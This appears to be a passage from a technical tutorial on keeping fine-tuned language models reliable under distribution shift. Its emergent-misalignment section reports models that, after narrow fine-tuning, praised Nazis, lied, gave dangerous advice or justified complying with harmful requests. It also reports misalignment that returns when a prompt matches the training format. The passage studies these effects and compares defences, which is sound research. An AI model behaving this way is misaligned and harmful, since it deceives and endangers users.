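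In a linear model, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. This is not true of a deep network, where averaging the weights of two good models can produce a useless one. For example, $f(x)=v\,b\,x$ computes $2x$ with $v=2$ and $b=1$, and also with $v=-2$ and $b=-1$, but averaging the two sets of weights gives $v=b=0$, so the output is always zero. This problem usually doesn't arise with fine-tuned models because they start from the same pretrained weights and stay in the same region of weight space.

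WiSE-FT also assumes that the pretrained model can already do the task. The original evidence comes mainly from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without fine-tuning by comparing it with the class names. A language model with a random new output layer can't yet do its task, so interpolating towards its initial weights isn't useful. The firm could instead start from a model that writes the label as a word, or use the weights from early in fine-tuning as $\theta_0$.

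Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, took the second route with models that solve mathematics problems step by step. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B for ten epochs, then averaged the latest weights with those from the end of the first epoch. They measured three things:

- Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is correct.
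- Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.
- Best@k is the accuracy of the answer that a majority vote or a scoring model picks from $k$ attempts.

If a model solves a problem with probability $\rho$, Pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-\rho)^k$. A model that always solves one of two problems and never the other has a Pass@4 of 50%. A model that solves each problem half the time has the same Pass@1 but a Pass@4 of 94%. Long fine-tuning pushed models towards the first pattern because they kept repeating a single line of reasoning. Pass@1 rose during training, while Pass@k peaked early and then fell.

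Interpolation improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, it raised Best@k for Gemma by 5 to 7%. The interpolated models also learned more from later reinforcement learning. But most of these tests used the same kind of problem as the training data, so they measure variety in the answers rather than robustness to a new source. The one OOD test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on general reasoning data. Interpolation again improved Pass@1 and Pass@k, but the benchmark, AIME24, contains only 30 problems.

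### Averaging several fine-tuned models

A search over learning rates and other settings leaves the firm with many fine-tuned models, of which it normally keeps one. A model soup averages the weights of $m$ of them:

$$\theta_{\text{soup}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\theta_j.$$

A soup takes no more compute to run than a single model, unlike an ensemble that averages predictions. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 70 CLIP models that differ only in their ImageNet fine-tuning settings. The OOD figures are averages over five natural shifts.

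| Model | ImageNet (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.4 | 48.0 |
| Best single model on the OOD sets | 78.1 | 50.7 |
| Average of all 70 | 79.9 | 51.4 |
| Average of a subset chosen by validation accuracy | 81.0 | 50.7 |

Without OOD labels, a practitioner would have kept the model that did best on ImageNet. Compared with that model, the average of all 70 scored 3.4 points higher OOD and half a point lower in distribution. Averaging two models is less dependable. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues merged every pair with a related method, many of the merged models did worse on both measures than the better model in the pair. Merging worked when fine-tuning had changed the two models in similar directions.

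MonoSoup needs only one fine-tuned model. It splits the change that fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix into a few strong directions and many weak ones, then shrinks each part by a factor that it calculates from the matrix. Like WiSE-FT, it moves the model back towards its pretrained weights, but by different amounts in different directions.

MonoSoup is one of the few methods here with OOD figures for text. Qwen3-0.6B was fine-tuned on mathematics and science questions with three groups of settings. The reported gains of 9.2 points on each of two variants of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are relative to the model before fine-tuning. Compared with plain fine-tuning, MonoSoup gained an average of 1.2 points on the three OOD benchmarks and 0.9 points on the two ID ones. The two GSM8K variants are also close to the training task, so there is little sign of effective robustness.

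### LoRA

LoRA limits the rank of the change to each weight matrix, but a low-rank change can still be large. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weights, nearly orthogonal to the pretrained ones, and that these directions cause forgetting.

*Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, the abstract of a workshop talk, argues that tuning only selected parts of a model can preserve pretrained information and improve OOD performance. Evidence from text tasks is less encouraging for LoRA and similar methods. Awadalla and colleagues found that question-answering models tuned with LoRA or prefix tuning followed the same trend as fully fine-tuned ones. Mosbach and colleagues got very similar results on HANS with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

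The most careful recent comparison is *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, October 2026), from the company Fiddler AI. It uses two 400-million-parameter Ettin models pretrained on the same data: an encoder, which reads the whole text at once, and a decoder, which reads from left to right and can generate text. The researchers trained both to label chatbot prompts as safe or unsafe, using about 29,000 prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset.

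With the encoder and 15 seeds per method, in-domain balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts) was 82.57% for LoRA and 84.63% for full fine-tuning. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 1.17 to 2.95 points, so full fine-tuning was better at the learning rates the researchers had fixed in advance.

They then searched six learning rates for each method on validation data and repeated the comparison with 15 new runs per method. LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, which met their criterion for equivalence. LoRA's original learning rate had been four times too high. Lee and colleagues drew the same lesson from variants of LoRA.

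The out-of-distribution tests were WildJailbreak, ToxicChat and OR-Bench. WildJailbreak contains synthetic prompts, many of them written to get around safety rules. ToxicChat contains real user prompts, and OR-Bench includes harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Model | Aegis 2.0, in domain (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | ToxicChat (%) | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9 |
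| Encoder, full fine-tuning | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 |
| Decoder, LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 |
| Decoder, full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 |
| Decoder with reasons, LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 |
| Decoder with reasons, full fine-tuning | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2 |
| Prompted 8-billion-parameter model | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 |

In the first two pairs, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on all three OOD tests. It was up to 5.8 points less accurate on WildJailbreak and ToxicChat, and it flagged a larger share of harmless OR-Bench prompts, by 10.8 points with the encoder and 20.3 points with the decoder. All of these scores come from the runs at the original learning rates, so they do not show whether a well-tuned LoRA is more or less robust. They also provide no evidence that LoRA protects a model against shift.

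Ministral 3 8B (bottom row), prompted without fine-tuning, did worse than every fine-tuned model in domain but better than all of them on WildJailbreak. On OR-Bench, it flagged only 2.6% of the harmless prompts while catching 94.7% of the toxic ones. The fine-tuned classifiers with an output layer also ranked prompts by risk less accurately than Ministral on all three OOD tests, so changing their decision threshold would not close the gap. As in BOSS, the prompted model was much larger than the fine-tuned ones, here about 20 times larger, and it may have seen the test data in pretraining.

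In the rows marked "with reasons", Alderete and colleagues trained the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict, so the reason cannot affect the verdict at test time. Even so, this training raised LoRA's accuracy on WildJailbreak by 13.3 points, more than twice the largest difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning on that test. Replacing the reasons with a fixed sentence of the same length brought no in-domain gain. The prompted 8-billion-parameter model wrote the reasons, so the smaller model may have learned some of the larger model's better judgement from them.

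## Fine-tuning chat models and reward models

Suppose the firm now wants a model that writes replies to customers instead of labelling their tweets. It takes a chat model that its developer has trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and fine-tunes it on replies that staff wrote to past reviews. A review has no single correct reply, and the model can go wrong in ways that a classifier cannot.

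The shift may be in the task, as when staff ask the reply-writing model to summarise a week of complaints. It may be in the prompt, as when someone rewords the instructions or adds a rule about refunds. It may also be in the model's behaviour, as when the model answers reviews politely but gives dangerous advice to a customer who asks how to repair a kettle.

Accuracy scores don't measure every effect of fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on worked solutions to about 20,000 mathematics problems. The model's score rose from 77.8% to 95.1% on MATH500 and from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but it also complied with harmful requests much more often.

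### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers of chat models call plain fine-tuning supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It trains the model to reproduce a reference response, using the same loss as for a classifier, summed over the response's tokens. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own response $y$ to each prompt $x$, and a program or another model gives the response a reward $r(x,y)$. Training maximises the average reward, which makes any responses that earn a high reward more likely. For a mathematics problem, the reward might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

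*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. The cards K, 6, 5 and 3 could therefore be solved with 10+6+5+3 in training, but needed a different formula in the test, such as (13−5)×(6−3). The other task, street navigation, used compass directions in training and "left" or "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

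| OOD test | Starting model (%) | After more SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. RL still needed a short SFT stage first to stabilize the model's output format.

### What the replies found

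The navigation score of 1.3% is so low that the model probably kept answering "north" when only "left" and "right" were accepted. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For Sokoban, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then renamed the commands in the prompt. Success fell from 98% to 0%. When they kept the new prompt but scored the answers by the old names, success was 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored a part of the prompt that had never varied during training.

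The experiments tested two changes to the training data. The first, varied prompts, used new random words for the four commands in every Sokoban example and various values for the face cards in the card examples. The second, worked reasoning, taught the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three sets of new command names and three harder versions of the puzzle.

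| Training | Sokoban, as trained (%) | New command names (%) | Harder puzzles (%) | Cards, as trained (%) | Cards with J, Q, K as 11, 12, 13 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 39 | 61 | 6 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 88 | 32 | 78 | 7 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100 | 58 | 46 | 95 | 86 |
| SFT, both | 100 | 98 | 57 | 96 | 89 |
| RL | 90 | 67 | 27 | 93 | 80 |

Varied prompts solved the renaming problem but hardly helped on the card rule that Chu and colleagues had used. That rule introduces numbers above 10, which the training cards never contained, and matching RL on it required worked reasoning.

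Three features of the experiment favour SFT. The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same tasks, so the SFT data partly reflected behaviour learned through RL. The RL runs seem to have used only the fixed prompts. The researchers picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the test variants, a form of oracle selection. The results show that SFT can teach robust behaviour when the data contain it, but a developer without such data may still need RL to produce them.

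Ren and colleagues studied whether fine-tuning on mathematics improves performance in other subjects. By default, they trained on solutions from Qwen3-32B, including its long reasoning and excluding wrong answers. After one epoch, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics but little better, or worse, at other tasks, which matches the usual finding that SFT generalizes poorly. Over eight epochs, most of the other scores fell at first, then rose above their starting level. For the same 640 training steps, repeating a small dataset worked better than passing once through a larger one. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while one pass over 20,000 examples gave 46.8%. Clear overfitting appeared only when they combined 16 epochs with a high, constant learning rate.

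The content of the training data mattered as well.

| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | Following instructions, IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Verified solutions with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
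| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on short solutions of mixed quality lowered all four scores, so researchers who used only those data would have concluded that SFT does not generalise. Model size also mattered: with the default data, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse.

Some transfer loss remained. A model trained on programming problems instead of mathematics scored 66.9% on LiveCodeBench, so mathematics training gave about 60% of the gain from programming training. The target drop, as Calderon and colleagues use the term, was 11.8 points.

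Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. With the same prompts and number of updates, SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. But SFT trained the model on solutions from another model more than twice its size, while GRPO trained it only on its own attempts, and the two methods used different amounts of compute. Ren and colleagues do not conclude that SFT is better in general.

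Training with long reasoning made the model less safe. The model learned to justify complying with harmful requests, using phrases such as "for educational purposes". Ren and colleagues found this pattern in 67.3% of responses after training with long reasoning, 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning, and 6.3% before training.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou et al., 2025) changes the loss instead of the data. It shows that the SFT gradient equals an RL gradient in which only the reference response earns a reward, and that this reward grows as the response becomes less likely under the model. The proposed method multiplies the loss on each token by $p$, the model's current probability for that token. This reduces the upward push on the token's score from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$, or from 0.99 to about 0.01 when $p = 0.01$. (Focal loss does the opposite and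 concentrates on unlikely tokens.) Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.3% on five mathematics tests before training, 23.6% after ordinary SFT and 37.2% with the new loss. The training data came from the same collection as the mixed-quality solutions in the table above, so the method may work mainly by ignoring poor solutions. It presumably also slows learning of anything to which the model initially assigns low probability.

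None of these replies tests a shift between natural sources of text, where some evidence also favors RL. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that RL consistently beat SFT in legal translation. It also cites two 2025 studies in which RL did better out of distribution, one on classifying documents and one on medical multiple-choice questions, where the lead was 8 points. Nobody seems to have checked whether varied prompts, verified reasoning and longer training would close those gaps too. A firm that has only a set of good responses and no way to score new ones has to use SFT in any case, and it can vary the wording of its instructions with almost no extra effort.

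### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can produce harmful behaviour far outside that task, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case. After training on code with hidden security flaws, GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

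The effect does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both random seeds. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In the seven runs that showed it, the last checkpoint without a significant effect had reached 93% of the final task performance on average, so early stopping can prevent the misalignment with little loss of performance. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, however, stopping early would have lost the transfer to new subjects, so a developer has to test checkpoints for both misalignment and transfer.

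Smaller models can still become misaligned after training on data other than insecure code. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave misaligned answers to general questions 4% of the time after training on insecure code, but 20 to 26% of the time after training on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice.

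### Five defences during training

Kaczér and colleagues took the position of a company that lets customers fine-tune its model through an interface. It cannot inspect every dataset, so it needs a defence that it can apply to all of them without spoiling harmless jobs. They compared five:

- A KL penalty adds $\lambda D_{\text{KL}}$ to the loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's token probabilities on the training examples have moved from those of the original model.
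- A feature-distance penalty, called LDIFS, adds $\lambda\lVert h_\theta-h_{\theta_0}\rVert^2$, where $h_\theta$ and $h_{\theta_0}$ are the internal representations in every fifth layer of the new and the original model.
- Persona-vector steering first computes an "evil" direction, the average difference between the model's internal states when it follows an evil system prompt and when it follows a helpful one. Training then runs with a multiple of this vector added to the internal state. Because the vector already supplies the bad trait, the weights have less reason to change towards it, and the developer removes the vector afterwards.
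- Inoculation prompting does the same in words. Every training example carries the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant", which is absent in later use.
- Interleaving mixes general, harmless conversations into the customer's data. Kaczér and colleagues added 5%.

They trained with LoRA on 5,400 examples from each of the four harmful datasets. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether answers to general questions were misaligned or incoherent. They also measured how well the model learned the narrow harmful behaviour itself. A high figure is good here because it shows that the defence does not block unusual customer data. They tested learning more directly with two harmless tasks, algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped and question answering in Faroese. The first three columns of figures are averages over the four harmful datasets.

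| Defence | Broad misalignment (%) | Incoherent answers (%) | Narrow behaviour learned (%) | Swapped operators, hardest level (%) | Faroese questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| Feature distance | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 39.2 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
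| Random general data | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 38.2 | 40.9 |
| Selected general data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 38.5 | 40.3 |

The feature-distance penalty did not help at the strength tested. Inoculation prompting helped only moderately here but worked well on the 32-billion-parameter version of the model. The persona vector gave the lowest broad misalignment but also prevented much of the narrow learning. Selected general data reduced misalignment nearly as much without blocking the narrow learning, though it left far more incoherent answers than the KL penalty or the persona vector.

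The KL penalty failed completely on swapped operators, where the model scored the same as before training on every level with changed meanings. The penalty applies to the very examples that the customer wants the model to learn, and it treats a new meaning for "+" in the same way as a new taste for bad advice. Suppose the original model is certain of the old answer and the divergence is the expected log-ratio under the original model. If the new model gives the new answer a probability of $p$, the loss is $-\ln p-\lambda\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at

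$$p=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=10$, the new answer never gets a probability above 0.09 and the model keeps giving the old one. Kaczér and colleagues used $\lambda=0.1$, for which the formula gives 0.91, so the simple account does not explain their result by itself. Their effective penalty may have been much stronger than one would expect from $\lambda=0.1$, because it also depends on the direction of the divergence and on whether the code sums or averages it over tokens.

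The KL penalty did no harm on Faroese, although the untrained model scored zero there too. The penalty seems to put a benign task at risk when the task contradicts something the model is confident about. The firm's replies are unlikely to do so, but a private code in which "A" stands for a rejected claim might.

In a small RL experiment, Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a defence and to 88% with the KL penalty, a difference that is hard to distinguish from noise with only 100 test problems. With the persona vector, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the vector's strength. This is probably because RL learns from the model's own attempts, and a model steered towards evil produces few that earn a reward. Interleaving and inoculation prompting did not reduce accuracy.

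### Choosing the general data

The selected data came from the same pool of harmless conversations as the random data. To choose them, Kaczér and colleagues looked for responses that a well-behaved model finds much more predictable than a misaligned one does. They deliberately trained several misaligned models on the harmful datasets other than the one under test. For each response $d$, they computed the average loss per token under the original model, $L_{\text{ok}}(d)$, and under the misaligned models, $L_{\text{mis}}(d)$. The score is

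$$s(d)=\frac{L_{\text{mis}}(d)-L_{\text{ok}}(d)}{L_{\text{ok}}(d)+\varepsilon},$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ stops responses with an unusually low loss from dominating the ranking. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so this is a measure of the gap in perplexity.) A response with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5, and one with losses of 2.1 and 2.0 scores about 0.05. Training on high-scoring responses works against misalignment because drifting towards the misaligned models would raise the loss on them.

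Many of the top responses were refusals, and including them made the model's answers to ordinary questions less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues therefore removed every response with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start. Without this filter, the selected responses led to about as much broad misalignment as random ones (2.3% against 2.2%). With the filter, they led to less misalignment than random ones on all four datasets, though each score comes from a single run.

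### Misalignment that needs a cue

A low misalignment rate on general questions can be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, a format that resembles the code data. Models first trained on insecure code alone still had this problem after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations. In models trained with inoculation prompting, system prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back, even when their meaning was innocent or the opposite of that prompt's.

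Dubiński and colleagues did not test the KL penalty, persona vectors or selected data. But interleaving also dilutes harmful data with harmless data, so it may have the same weakness despite its 1% result. Inoculating the model before the final fine-tuning does not fully solve this either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that this lowered OOD misalignment from 41% to 17%, about as well as ordinary inoculation prompting. The firm should therefore ask its fine-tuned model general questions both in plain form and in the format of its training prompts.

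### Robust reward models

When no program can check a response, developers train a reward model to score it. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. If $r$ is the score, $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the other, the usual loss is

$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The reward model's loss is 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. RL then trains the chat model to produce responses that score highly, so errors in the reward model carry over into the chat model's behavior.

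Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, trained reward models for the worst case within a set distance of the training data. In each batch of $n$ pairs with losses $L_i$, they choose weights $q_i$ that add up to 1 and solve

$$\max_q\sum_i q_iL_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac12\sum_i\left|q_i-\frac1n\right|\le\rho.$$

The reward model then takes a training step on the weighted loss. The solution moves a share $\rho$ of the weight from the easiest pairs to the hardest one. In a batch of ten with $\rho=0.2$, the two easiest pairs get zero weight and the weight on the hardest rises from 0.1 to 0.3. With $\rho=1$, the hardest pair gets all the weight. The method resembles GroupDRO but needs no group labels.

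Gemma-2B-it was trained on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public collection, and tested on RewardBench, where the model has to pick the better of two responses. The figures are means and standard errors over five runs.

| $\rho$ | Difficult chat (%) | Reasoning (%) | Average of four categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain) | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
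| 0.2 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

The best of the six settings, selected on the test set itself, averages 0.6 points above plain training, or about one standard error of the difference. The gain on reasoning is larger but comes with a loss on difficult chat. A large $\rho$ clearly hurts performance. This is expected because, as with JTT, emphasising the hardest examples also emphasises wrong labels. The large errors also suggest that some runs collapsed while others worked.

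Hidden-state regularisation is meant to address the risk that training a new scoring layer may damage what the language model already knows. According to Mandal and colleagues, *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) trains the scoring layer together with a layer that generates text, and the two share an internal representation. That representation must then stay useful for language as well as for predicting preferences, which is also the aim of R3F.

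*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists published RewardBench averages for reward models with the same base model and data source. With 40,000 training pairs, a plain reward model scored 64.5% and one with hidden-state regularisation scored 69.5%. With 400,000 pairs, they scored 68.2% and 71.5%. Label smoothing lowered the plain model's score by 3.4 points with the smaller set and raised it by 3.9 points with the larger one. The paper's own method penalises changes in score between adjacent tokens when the second was highly predictable, and it reached about 76% with either set.

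These comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. Mandal and colleagues followed the training recipe from the hidden-state paper, yet their plain model scored 72.3%, higher than the published 71.5% for the regularised one. When Zhou and colleagues reran hidden-state regularisation on 40,000 pairs, it scored 73.0% instead of 69.5%. Two runs of what should be the same method can differ by 3 to 4 points, which is as large as most of the claimed gains.

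### How realistic the RewardBench shift is

RewardBench comes from different sources than Unified-Feedback, but much of it is constructed. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), RewardBench takes many pairs from two existing chat benchmarks and adds adversarial examples, pairs of correct and buggy programs, and requests that a model should or should not refuse. The paper also found that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse chat models after RL.

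*RewardBench 2* (2025) uses mostly unseen prompts from real people, and leading models score at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. This is closer to a natural shift in prompts, like the one in LENS, although the new test also asks for the best of four responses, which is harder to guess. *RewardBench 2* also reports that a reward model works best when it comes from the same model family as the chat model being trained, which a benchmark with fixed responses cannot capture. During RL, the chat model's responses drift away from those the reward model learned to judge, and Mandal and colleagues cite evidence that the score can keep rising while true quality falls. The firm would learn more by having staff rank a few hundred replies from its own partly trained model than from a benchmark score.

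### Preference training and planted shortcuts

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the chat model on preference pairs without a reward model. It replaces the score $r(x,y)$ in the loss above with

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that it gave before training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training discourages departures from the original model. Mandal and colleagues also applied their reweighting to DPO. With $\rho=0.4$, accuracy at picking the preferred response rose from 61.1% to 64.4% on one OOD set and changed from 69.2% to 68.5% on another. ID accuracy also rose, from 60.9% to 62.2%, so part of the gain may come from better training in general.

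Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO, a related method that needs only a good-or-bad label for each response, in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They planted shortcuts in 10% or 90% of the training data. Among the affected examples, every preferred answer contained a date in one case, and every correct answer to a mathematics problem lay between 1 and 5 in another. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test questions with 10% and then 90% of the data affected, averaged over Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

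| Task and shortcut | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | KTO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Mathematics, certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Questions on a document, dates | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a document, answer late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions on a document, "no answer" preferred | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

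Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are more robust in mathematics and that SFT is stronger on documents. The figures are at least as consistent with DPO having barely changed the models. DPO's accuracy on documents stays between 28% and 31% whatever the training data contained. DPO also ran for only one epoch at a learning rate of 0.000003, while SFT ran for three epochs at nearly seven times that rate. SFT would then have taught the models more of everything, including how to answer questions about documents and, when 90% of the preferred responses were "no answer", how to decline.

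Accuracy for the untuned models would help to decide between the two readings, but Shuieh and colleagues do not report it. A firm that compares SFT with DPO on its own replies should also test the original chat model and count how often each version repeats a habit from the training data, such as apologising to customers who have no complaint.

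## Matching the method to the shift and collecting target data

Each robustness method addresses a particular kind of failure. Balancing groups, for example, can weaken a shortcut but cannot teach a model slang that never appeared in its training data. The firm should therefore find out why its model fails on tweets before choosing a method.

### Comparing the inputs

Unlabelled tweets are enough for a first check of the shift. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) compared the 10,000 most frequent words in several kinds of text, excluding words such as "the". News and reviews had 40% of these words in common, and both overlapped strongly with text like RoBERTa's pretraining data. Scientific papers overlapped much less.

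The firm can also train a small classifier to tell reviews from tweets. If the classifier does no better than chance on new examples, it has found no difference between the sources. If it is nearly always right, the words it relies on are a clue to what has changed.

Measures of distribution shift are an uncertain guide to accuracy. The survey *Domain Divergences* (2020) cites work in which the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sources predicted how much accuracy sentiment classifiers would lose. But Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which the same measure failed to predict BERT's performance on the genres of MultiNLI. Tamang and colleagues note that there is still no settled best practice for detecting shifts in high-dimensional data.

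Measures of the inputs alone also miss a change in how a feature relates to the label. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this in *OoD-Bench* on coloured digits, using maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between two collections of data. The distance was 1.00 when a new colour appeared but only 0.01 when the link between colour and label was reversed. The firm needs labels to detect a change in that link.

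### Splitting the drop

With a small labelled sample, the firm can estimate how much each kind of change costs. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two sources on the kinds of text that both contain. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities of text $x$ among reviews and tweets, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's error rates on such a text in each source. The shared distribution $S$ gives most weight to texts that are common in both:

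$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

The rise in error then has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The weights come from the classifier that separates reviews from tweets, where $\pi(x)$ is the probability it gives that text $x$ is a tweet. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of reviews and tweets, each review gets a weight proportional to $\pi(x)$ and each tweet a weight proportional to $1-\pi(x)$, so reviews that look like tweets and tweets that look like reviews get the most weight.

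In this invented example, accuracy falls from 91% on reviews to 50% on tweets.

| Kind of text | Share of reviews (%) | Share of tweets (%) | Share of $S$ (%) | Error on reviews (%) | Error on tweets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 75 | 25 | 60 | 5 | 25 |
| Terse remarks | 25 | 25 | 40 | 21 | 45 |
| Slang and hashtags | 0 | 50 | 0 | n/a | 65 |

Of the 41 points lost, 2.4 come from a larger share of terse remarks, which were already hard. Cai and colleagues suggest reweighting the existing training data to address this part. Another 21.6 points come from higher error rates on kinds of text that both sources contain, perhaps because "neutral" means something different on Twitter. For this part, they suggest new labels or additional input features. The remaining 17 points come from slang and hashtags, for which they suggest labelled examples of the unfamiliar texts.

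Cai and colleagues tested the method on census tables and satellite images, not on text. With tweets, the classifier may identify where nearly every text came from by its length, which would leave few shared texts and a noisy estimate. The firm could then compare broader properties, such as topic. They also warn that the division between the first and third parts is somewhat arbitrary.

### Sorting the errors

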